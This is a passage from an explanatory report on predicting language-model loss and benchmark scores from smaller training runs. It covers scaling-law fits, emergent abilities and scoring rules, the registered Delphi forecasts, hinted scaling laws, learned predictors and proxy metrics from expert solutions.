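| 1,000,000 | 1.82 | 1.69 |

A forecaster whose largest run is at 100 could hardly tell these laws apart, yet their forecasts at 1,000,000 differ by 0.13. The forecaster would need larger runs or less noisy measurements to find out which is right.

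### Using the curve to choose a recipe

Developers can use a fitted curve to express the effect of a change to the training recipe in terms of compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a baseline model at each rung of a ladder and fitting loss L to compute C with L = aC^b + c, where b is negative. The developers then train models with the proposed change. If one of these reaches loss L, the baseline would have needed ((L − c)/a)^(1/b) FLOPs to match it. The gain in efficiency is this number divided by the compute the changed model used. For example, if b is −0.154, a change that removes 5% of the reducible loss has the same effect as training the baseline with about 40% more compute.

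The Beam developers accept a change only if the gain appears reliably at every rung and the change does not harm stability or benchmark results. They also restrict their small models' training text to match the limits of the final run. If a large model will have to train on the same text several times, small models trained only on fresh text will not show how much the repetition hurts.

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the question of where to put a network's normalisation layers, which help stabilise it. The original 2017 design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, put these layers after each main block ("post-norm"). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting them before each block ("pre-norm"). Lourie and colleagues trained both versions at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using 128 to 512 combinations of settings in each case.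 By their figures, the comparison used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

Curves for the pre-norm and post-norm designs were each fitted on the two smaller model sizes and checked on the largest. Pre-norm did better over the tested range and was easier to tune. Many post-norm runs clustered around a poor loss, even at the largest size. However, the forecast for much larger models depended on an assumption about the irreducible loss. The curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than any trained if each design had its own value for this loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one value.

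The researchers chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the curves were most reliable. This is a sensible judgement, but they made it knowing which design the field had already accepted. Comparing two designs that nobody has tried at scale would be a stronger test. The researchers also limit their method to changes in the model, since changing the training data can alter which abilities a model has at a given loss.

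### Carrying hyperparameters to a larger model

Nobody can afford 256 trial runs of a frontier model, so developers have to choose its hyperparameters using smaller runs. One approach adjusts the network's internal scaling so that the best value of each hyperparameter stays the same at every model size. Another measures how the best values change across small models and extrapolates the trend. Lourie and colleagues think many methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters than small ones.

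The length of a run matters as well as the size of the model. Bu and colleagues divide both the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady pull on the parameters towards zero) by the square root of the number of training steps, so quadrupling the steps halves both. Marin's *About Delphi* gives a rule that lowers the learning rate more slowly, multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the 628 billion tokens of the largest Delphi run, this factor is 0.19, while a square-root rule in tokens would give 0.06. The teams use different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters, so each rule may suit its own team's training setup.

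Filatov, Wang and colleagues, in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, looked for a common principle behind such rules. Across two optimisers and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, they found that the best pair of learning rate and batch size always gave the output layer the same operator norm, a measure of how much the layer can amplify its input. Several pairs reach that norm but only one is best, so the norm can rule out bad settings but not identify the best pair.

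These rules are empirical laws too, and a loss forecast depends on them. If a rule fails at a new size, the large model will be badly tuned and its loss will be higher than predicted, even if the loss formula is correct.

### Forecasts of large runs

Marin's registered forecast for the Delphi ladder is an unusually open test because the team also released the models. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes 88 training runs on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematical text. The team used 81 of them to test seven compute budgets, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At each budget, they trained models of several sizes and gave the larger ones less text so that every run used the same amount of compute. The model size with the lowest loss showed how best to divide that budget between model size and training text.

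The other seven runs tested the forecasts. There were three at 10²¹ FLOPs and three at 10²², with different random starting points, and one at 10²³. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for these seven runs, measuring the errors in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural:

| Forecast | Average error (nats) |
|---|---|
| Marin's own earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the 81 smaller runs | 0.149 |
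| Hoffmann's formula with a learned correction | 0.009 |

Marin's forecast was about eight times more accurate than the standard formula fitted to the same small runs, so good small runs were not enough to ensure an accurate forecast. The learned correction, which came from a general-purpose prediction model, was more accurate still, but its designers tested it after the results were known. The correction's error also grew with training compute, from 0.005 nats at 10²¹ FLOPs to 0.032 at 10²³.

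An average error of 0.018 nats would be 0.7% of a loss of 2.5. Marin's published error of 0.2% for the largest run may therefore be lower than its usual error, although the two figures may use different measures of loss. There was also only one run at that size, so nobody knows how much a different random start would have changed the result.

Marin has since repeated the exercise with a different kind of network, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported that the team had registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. Backlist, which republished the post, says the run beat this forecast. A lower loss than predicted is good for the developer, but it is still a forecasting error, and the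 size of that error matters.

Bu and colleagues predicted the loss throughout a run as well as at the end. They found that the loss curves of models of different sizes nearly coincide after rescaling if the models train on the same number of tokens per parameter and use the same learning rate schedule. Using models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, they predicted the whole curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. A developer could use such a curve to notice that a large run is going wrong before it finishes. Their method needs larger models than Lourie's, and they recommend at least 2 billion parameters when training on 20 tokens per parameter.

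Bu and colleagues also applied it to MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters that trained on 50 trillion tokens. Extrapolating by a factor of about 130 in compute, they predicted its final loss to within 0.3%. Although the model is much larger than Marin's, this is weaker evidence than Marin's forecast because they made the prediction after the run had finished, used Microsoft's law for the final loss, and fitted the shape of the curve to three early checkpoints from the same run.

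Percentages of the total loss also make forecasts look more precise than they are, because the total includes the irreducible part. Microsoft's law for this series is

L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^(−0.177).

MAI-Base-2 used roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, counting only the 80 billion parameters active for each token. At that budget the law gives a loss of about 0.80, of which only 0.11 is reducible. An error of 0.3% in the total loss is therefore an error of about 2% in the reducible part, equivalent to about 13% of the compute. That is accurate enough to plan a budget, but not to choose between two recipes whose efficiency differs by 5%.

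## Why is task performance harder to predict than loss?

A developer who can forecast a planned model's loss to within a fraction of a percent may not know whether it will add three-digit numbers correctly. Loss averages over a large sample of text, whereas a task score depends on a few specific tokens and how they are scored. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from the scoring and how much from the models.

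### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which models scored no better than chance over a wide range of sizes, then well above chance at larger sizes. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, at about 2 × 10²² training FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ training FLOPs before their scores rose on the same test.

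Failures at small scale have misled developers. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without the design change they had suggested, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

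Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the way researchers score answers creates such jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers marked correct |
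|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but most of the gain in the score comes at the end.

Real tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, but their experiments fitted the general pattern. They had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored each answer by how many tokens had to change to correct it, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. Even under all-or-nothing scoring, larger test sets showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

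This explains the shape of the curve, but it does not make the ability useful any earlier, since an accountant cannot use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct. The argument does give forecasters a quantity that starts to improve while the score is still flat. In the example, the logarithm of the score is −10 times the loss per token, so anyone who could forecast that loss could forecast the score. In Mill's terms, the law for each token still holds, and the results combine by multiplication. Schaeffer drew a similar conclusion in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

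Wei and his co-authors had considered this explanation in 2022 and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". For six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved while the score stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict where the score would start to rise. Many of their examples were also classification tasks, in which the model only picks one of a few given answers and does not have to get every token right in a long string.

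### How a multiple-choice test hides progress

Multiple-choice scores have a problem of their own. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

1. The evaluator starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
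2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed answers gives the correct answer's share.
4. The model gets the point if the correct answer has the largest share.

Using models from five families, the researchers measured how closely the result of each step tracked training compute on each question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 made no difference because it doesn't change the order of the models. Step 3 cut the figure to about 40%, and step 4 weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

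The link between loss and task performance breaks at step 3 because the score there also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model scores a point. If one wrong answer gets 0.5, the model scores nothing, even though the correct answer still has a probability of 0.4.

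A score can therefore get worse while the loss on the correct answer gets better, as in this invented question:

| Model | Correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two together | Correct answer's share | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 40% | Yes |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 33% | No |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 63% | Yes |

The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 3.0 to 1.6. The medium model fails because it has learned that one wrong answer sounds plausible but not yet why that answer is wrong. In the real data, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise together as compute increased. But even when the correct answer's probability was the same, the probability of the wrong answers varied by many orders of magnitude.

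A smoother scoring rule does not make performance easier to predict. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. The 2023 reply used it to make jumps in performance disappear, but the 2024 study found that it tracked compute no better than the shares did, since it also depends on the wrong answers.

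These correlations describe single questions, but forecasters usually want the average score over a whole test. Each question is scored 0 or 1, so its score will follow compute only loosely even if the average rises steadily. The researchers reply that the fluctuations don't simply cancel out, because the average probability of wrong answers is a poor guide to how probable the most likely wrong answer is on any given question. That is a good objection to calculating a test score from the loss on correct answers alone, but it does not rule out fitting a curve directly to the average score.

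### Thresholds that survive smooth scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that scoring rules don't explain, because even a smooth measure showed no progress beforehand. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested saved versions throughout training on 12 sets of tasks. On eight of these, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

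The researchers then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. The threshold remained under both metrics. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. If each of the four options is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model uses the questions. A model's score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 just because it stops favouring one letter, and real progress starts below 0.75. They read the 2023 reply as showing that only the largest model had passed the equivalent mark on the four rescored BIG-Bench tasks.

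The same reasoning may explain why Marin saw the Delphi models' probabilities for correct answers rise smoothly while their accuracy stayed near chance. If the probabilities of wrong answers rise just as fast, the model gets better at writing plausible answers but no better at choosing between them.

Du's team did not rescore GSM8K with a smooth measure, so all-or-nothing marking could still account for the jump there. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their training text and tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A forecaster who knew the threshold for a task could calculate when a model would reach it. With the amount of training text fixed, Hoffmann's loss formula reduces to L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ combines the two terms that no longer change and N₀ is a fitted constant. Setting L equal to the threshold η gives the model size at which the ability appears:

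N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

But Du's team found η by watching models cross it. The flat part of the curve gave no hint of where it would end.

Some thresholds may come from the structure of the network, or from competition between tasks for a small model's limited capacity. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that, at a given level of difficulty, a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve. Wei's team had suggested that the number of layers needed for sequential reasoning might grow at least in proportion to the number of steps. A limit of this kind exists whatever the scoring rule. Someone who knew how many layers a task required could predict which models would fail, but for most practical tasks nobody knows the number.

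### Scores that fall or follow no clear trend

Scores on some tasks get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. For example, when asked to end a famous saying with an unusual word, a larger model may do worse because it has memorised the usual ending more firmly. If a still larger model learns to follow the instruction instead, its score will recover and the curve will be U-shaped. A forecaster who had seen only the falling part would wrongly predict further decline.

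The effect of a training method can also reverse as models get larger. Wei's team cites an experiment in which instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved models of about 100 billion. A developer who had tried it only on the smaller models would have had good reason to abandon it. Other researchers soon got instruction tuning to work in smaller models with a different design, so the size at which it starts to help is not fixed.

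*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) used loss to predict the average score over many tasks and left the prediction of individual tasks to future work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from that study individually and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a simple predictable curve. The other 28 got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too noisily, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

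The 39% leaves out some tasks on which larger models do better. A task with a sudden rise counts as irregular because its curve is hard to extend from the early points. Some irregular results come from the experiment rather than the task. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models with similar losses, but a trend appeared in another group with a wider range of losses. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and improved smoothly in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options. These cases make the exact percentage less important, but they don't make forecasting easier, because a forecaster has to know whether a curve will hold in a new setting.

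Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large text collections, by plotting their scores on a conversational question-answering test against their loss. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did so when it was measured on computer code in 100 programming languages.

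### Simple laws under controlled training

The most optimistic evidence comes from researchers at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, using one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. When they kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed, accuracy Q on each of 12 benchmarks roughly followed

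−ln Q = A/C^α,

where C is compute and A and α are different for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first removed the effect of guessing, so that 25% on a four-option test counted as 0 and 40% counted as 0.2.

This formula can produce an S-shaped curve from only two fitted numbers. Suppose ten times more compute halves −ln Q, which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. A model family that starts at 0.1% would then rise to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% with each tenfold increase. The ten-token example gives the same formula if the loss per token falls towards zero as a power law, because −ln Q is ten times that loss. A real benchmark mixes questions of different lengths and difficulty, so this is not a full explanation, and Krajewski and colleagues say they do not have one.

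They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on GSM8K.

This is a good result, but on an easier problem than the one Lourie, Hu and Cho described. The Apple team fitted each curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, which excludes the flat region where emergence makes scores hard to predict. They also extrapolated by less than a factor of seven, whereas Marin's forecast of the largest Delphi model's loss covered a factor of 300. They did not test the effect of post-training. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a benchmark score can be quite predictable once models have begun to make progress, as long as the training recipe stays the same.

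Training data strongly affects how much compute a model needs before its scores begin to improve. Judging from the errors the Apple team reports for GSM8K, its larger models scored somewhere around 58% with no more than about 4 × 10²² FLOPs, while the largest Delphi model scored 25.9% with 10²³. One likely reason is that a tenth of Apple's training text came from a dataset of mathematical reasoning. When the team trained models on C4 alone, the formula still worked for eight general tasks, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance. A compute threshold measured on one family of models can therefore be badly wrong for another.

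### When can loss stand in for capability?

If models with the same loss have the same abilities, a developer can compare training methods by loss and ignore noisy benchmarks. There is good evidence that they do when they are trained on the same data. In Du's experiments, models of different sizes followed the same curve of score against loss, and so did 28 smaller models that the team trained separately. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, relies on this correspondence to compare network designs. It reports that Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that the correspondence holds across changes in model size, hyperparameters, network design and even tokeniser, as long as the pretraining data stays fixed.

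A large improvement in one skill may barely change a model's total loss if that skill involves only a small share of the text. Suppose 1% of the text is mathematics and the total loss is 2.00. If the loss on mathematics falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the total falls by only 0.005, or 0.25%, which is about the size of the error in Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model. Total loss can still track mathematical ability within one family of models, because the models get better at all kinds of text together. But if the developer changes the data mixture, mathematics may improve while other text gets worse, and total loss no longer shows whether the model has improved at mathematics.

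Several studies have found lower loss without better performance. van Adrichem and colleagues cite three of them as a reason to forecast accuracy directly, and Du and colleagues describe two others. Seongjin Shin and colleagues found that when the pretraining text changed, lower loss did not always bring better performance on tasks learned from examples in the prompt. Yi Tay and colleagues found that models with different architectures could have the same pretraining loss but perform differently after further training on a task. Du and colleagues reply that their own result concerns models prompted without further training.

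Loss is a reasonable substitute for capability when a developer compares models pretrained on the same text. It is much less reliable when the training data differ or after post-training, and frontier developers routinely change both their data and their post-training. Even when models with equal loss do have similar abilities, developers can't use that alone to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached yet.

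### Weak and strong scaling hypotheses

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. An experiment could refute the weak version, for example if loss stopped falling as compute increased. They argue that no experiment could refute the strong version in its present form. It does not specify which abilities will appear or when, so if a larger model shows no new abilities, a supporter can still claim that the next one will.

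Their criticism applies to the general claim that scale will bring surprises, but the experiments on both sides support more specific claims. Du's results imply that another model with the same training data, tokeniser and design will do no better than guessing on MMLU while its loss is above 2.2. A single such model that scored well at a loss of 2.4 would refute this. Krajewski's formula predicts particular scores, so it could be refuted the same way. The researchers disagree about whether a law for one named ability, learned from weaker models, still holds for stronger ones, but none of them disputes the weak hypothesis.

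The word "emergent" obscures this because people use it for both sharp changes and unpredictable ones. The ten-token score rises sharply, but it can be predicted from a forecast of the loss on those tokens. The probabilities behind a multiple-choice answer may change smoothly and still surprise a forecaster, because a wrong answer has become more likely than the right one. Unpredictability is the greater concern for safety teams, since they can prepare for a sharp rise if they know roughly where it will occur.

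Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions before an experiment and use several kinds of scoring rule. For an emergent ability, registering a prediction would mean naming the ability, the test and the amount of compute at which the ability should appear. They add that the test may not measure the intended ability, because an exam that measures reasoning in people may measure something else in a language model.

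## Which methods predict a large model's task scores from small models?

To predict a large model's task score, a forecaster needs a measure that already varies among small models while their scores are still flat. Researchers have tried the loss on the correct answers, the score when the model gets help, the early part of the large model's own training run, agreement with an expert's solution, and the score after extra training on the task. In published tests, each has beaten a simpler forecast, but two have mostly been used to predict the rest of a training run already under way.

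### Two steps through the loss on the answers

The standard method first predicts a loss, then converts it into a task score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested it on two target models from the OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They predicted the targets' scores from a "ladder" of 16 smaller models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, with the same data mixture as the targets. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets.

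The first step predicts the task loss, which is the model's loss on the text of the correct answers. For each task, the researchers measured this loss in bits per byte, a close relative of bits per character, and fitted Hoffmann's formula to it. The second step turns the task loss L into accuracy with an S-curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score of a model that only guesses, a + b is the maximum score, L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k sets the steepness (it is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises). They fitted the curve to about 1,400 checkpoints saved during the ladder runs. They smoothed the measurements over neighbouring checkpoints and discarded the first tenth of each run as too noisy. They also added an artificial point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%, which prevents a poor fit on tasks where all the small models do badly.

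The forecasts for both targets were within 2 points of the real scores on four of the eight tasks: MMLU and three tests of everyday common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa). The average error over all eight tasks was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. This is a long extrapolation, since the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, which used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

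The MMLU result depends on how the researchers scored the test. They counted the answer whose full text had the lowest loss as the model's choice. More often, the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter. Models show no skill in that format until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder that stops at 1.3 billion could not have forecast scores in it.

ARC-Challenge had the worst forecasts, off by about 17% of the true score for both targets. Bhagia and colleagues attribute such errors partly to noise. In a 1.3-billion-parameter run, tasks whose loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints had larger forecast errors (a correlation of 0.82). A developer can check for these fluctuations before training the large model. Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text. This cut the ARC-Challenge error from 16.9% to 1.4%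 for the smaller target, but raised the MMLU error from 0.7% to 5.0% for the larger one. Picking the better loss for each task after seeing the results would therefore overstate how accurate a forecast made beforehand could have been.

Researchers disagree about whether the intermediate step helps. When Bhagia's team predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error rose above 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly with a power law worked better, and argue that a two-step forecast compounds the errors of both steps. But they extrapolated only a short way, from models that already scored above chance. Neither result shows which approach is better in general.

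The two-step method fails when every model in the ladder scores near zero, because the second step then has no rise in scores to fit. Marin avoided this problem when forecasting the Delphi models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by fitting the second step to outside models, many of them stronger. van Adrichem and colleagues later tried both versions on GSM8K. With the small Delphi models alone, the forecast stayed near zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. With eleven outside models added, the S-curve fitted well, but small errors in the predicted loss caused large errors in the predicted score. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% while the loss falls by 0.20 bits per byte. In the middle of that rise, an error of only 0.02 bits per byte moves the forecast from 50% to 61%. A frontier developer also has no stronger outside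 models to include in the fit.

### Hinted scaling laws

In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues proposed making the test easier until small models can score on it. They give the model a hint of adjustable size H, where H = 0 is the original test, and measure how accuracy changes with both the hint and the training compute. They produce the hints in three ways:

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% of it.
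- **Masking** shows the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out. At H = 0.3, 70% of the words are missing.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger "teacher" model influence every token. Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities, and this method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the small model.

For truncation and masking, the researchers remove the final answer from the solution so that the model cannot simply copy it. They then fit one formula to all the models and hint levels at once, which they call the floored sigmoid:

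accuracy = max(F, K + (A − K) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, K and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve, and F is a floor on the forecast. The three β values set how fast accuracy rises with compute and hints, and where the rise begins. Entering a larger model's compute and setting H to zero gives the forecast for that model.

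The formula assumes that hints and compute add together inside the S-curve, so that one can always be exchanged for the other at the same rate. This is composition of causes on a scale of log-odds. It is easiest to see in an invented case with F and K at zero and A at 100%:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.6 | H = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.1% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.4% | 20% | 50% |

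A few hundred problems are enough to measure the hinted scores, but the unhinted scores are too close to zero. At H = 0.8, ten times more compute raises the odds of a right answer from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. Adding 0.2 to the hint also multiplies the odds by four. Removing the larger model's entire hint of 0.8 therefore divides its odds by 4⁴ = 256, from 1:1 to 1:256. A model at 10²³ FLOPs has a thousand times more compute than the larger model, which multiplies the odds by 4³ = 64. Its forecast odds without a hint are therefore 1:4, or a 20% chance of a right answer. If noise had changed the measured effect of 0.2 of hint from a factor of 4 to 4.4, the forecast would have been 15%.

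On the real Delphi ladder, a law fitted with logit mixing to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 points, while the standard curve was off by 13. The researchers also tested four families of post-trained models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. For these models, they averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. Across all the families, including Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

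Part of this improvement comes from cases where the standard curve makes very large errors. Fitted to only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score near 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. But hinting did better in 17 of the 19 forecasts that used truncation and masking, so the improvement isn't due only to a few large errors.

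Some ways of making a test easier would not work. As a control, the researchers gave the model the correct answer with probability H. Two models that both score zero without help will then score the same at every hint level, so their scores don't show which is closer to solving the problems. Part of a worked solution is more useful because a better model can do more with it.

This also explains where the simpler hints fail. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation, even when they saw the whole solution. For extrapolations beyond tenfold on Delphi, forecasts from masking were much too low and those from truncation were much too high. Their average did well because the errors largely cancelled, but they may not cancel on another test.

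Logit mixing gives weak models more help, but it needs a teacher that splits text into the same tokens. For Delphi, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the solution in its prompt. Most of the post-trained families had no suitable outside teacher. When the researchers used a larger model from the same family instead, the smaller Qwen2.5 models sometimes scored higher than the larger ones. The small models' logits favored their top tokens less strongly, so the same H gave the teacher more influence over them. At H = 1, the teacher's top token ranked first after mixing in 51% of disagreements with the 0.5-billion-parameter model but only 37% with the 7-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely fixed the problem, though the researchers devised this fix after seeing the results.

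Random variation between training runs also has a large effect on forecast error. Across different choices of fitted models, the Delphi forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged up to three runs at each budget, and by 10.2 points with one run per budget. A developer who adopts the method should plan for repeated small runs. Delphi is the only real model ladder in the study, and its largest model already existed when the researchers designed their method. A registered forecast for a model that nobody has trained yet would be better evidence.

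### Learned predictors

All the forecasts described so far depend on someone choosing the right formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network trained on accuracy curves from past training runs. The network takes as input a model's earlier scores, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts a range for the model's score at a chosen later point.

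The researchers trained this network on 144 public training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 sets of pretraining text. Each run had scores on 66 multiple-choice and other classification tasks. They then gave the network the first 20% of a new run and used it to predict the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves that convert loss into accuracy. The S-curves had an advantage, because the researchers gave them the true loss at each later point instead of a predicted one.

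About 90% of the improvement came from using the earlier scores and a flexible model, and the rest came from the individual token probabilities. The network's ranges were also fairly well calibrated, since those meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. For pairs of runs with different settings, the network correctly predicted which would end up scoring higher 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves.

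An average error of 2 points is less impressive on tasks where scores vary little. On MMLU, the network was off by 2.0 points, while always guessing the average score from the training runs would be off by 3.9. The network's success is much clearer on HellaSwag, where it was off by 0.5 points and the same guess would be off by 6.6.

The network also worked on models quite unlike its training examples, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The S-curves' errors were about four times as large on these models as on new runs of familiar models. But the network needs data from the start of the run it is forecasting, so it can help a developer decide whether to stop a large run after a fifth of the compute, but it cannot predict the model's scores before the run starts. The researchers have not tested it on tasks where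 the model has to write out an answer, such as GSM8K.

### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the next step when given most of the solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running a solution through the model and recording how it ranks each actual next token. The solutions can come from a human expert or a stronger model. One proxy metric is the share of tokens among the model's five most likely choices, and another is how uncertain the model was at each point. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 metrics, all from a single pass through the text.

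They first used these metrics to rank 18 existing reasoning models on tests in mathematics, science and programming. A combination of metrics, chosen using other tests, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Loss on general web text had a correlation of only 0.36. Ranking existing models this way helps in choosing among them, but it does not forecast how a larger model will score.

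In their second experiment, they did use small models, of 4 to 90 million parameters, to predict which of 25 pretraining datasets would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. One metric correctly ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Comparing the small models' benchmark scores would take about 10,000 times more compute to do equally well. The method ranks datasets but doesn't predict the larger model's score.

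In the third experiment, Patel and colleagues forecast scores, but within a single training run. They used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to predict its scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. Forecasts from the proxy metrics were off by an average of 2.4 points over ten tests, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxy metrics were the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, but they did better on average because they avoided the largest errors, such as those of about 13 points from loss on ARC-Challenge and from compute on CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the proxy metrics were 6.9 points off, while the forecast from compute was almost exact.

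No metric was best in all three experiments, so a forecaster needs earlier results to choose one. The researchers also note that nobody has shown that the smooth curves they found within a run continue from one model size to the next.

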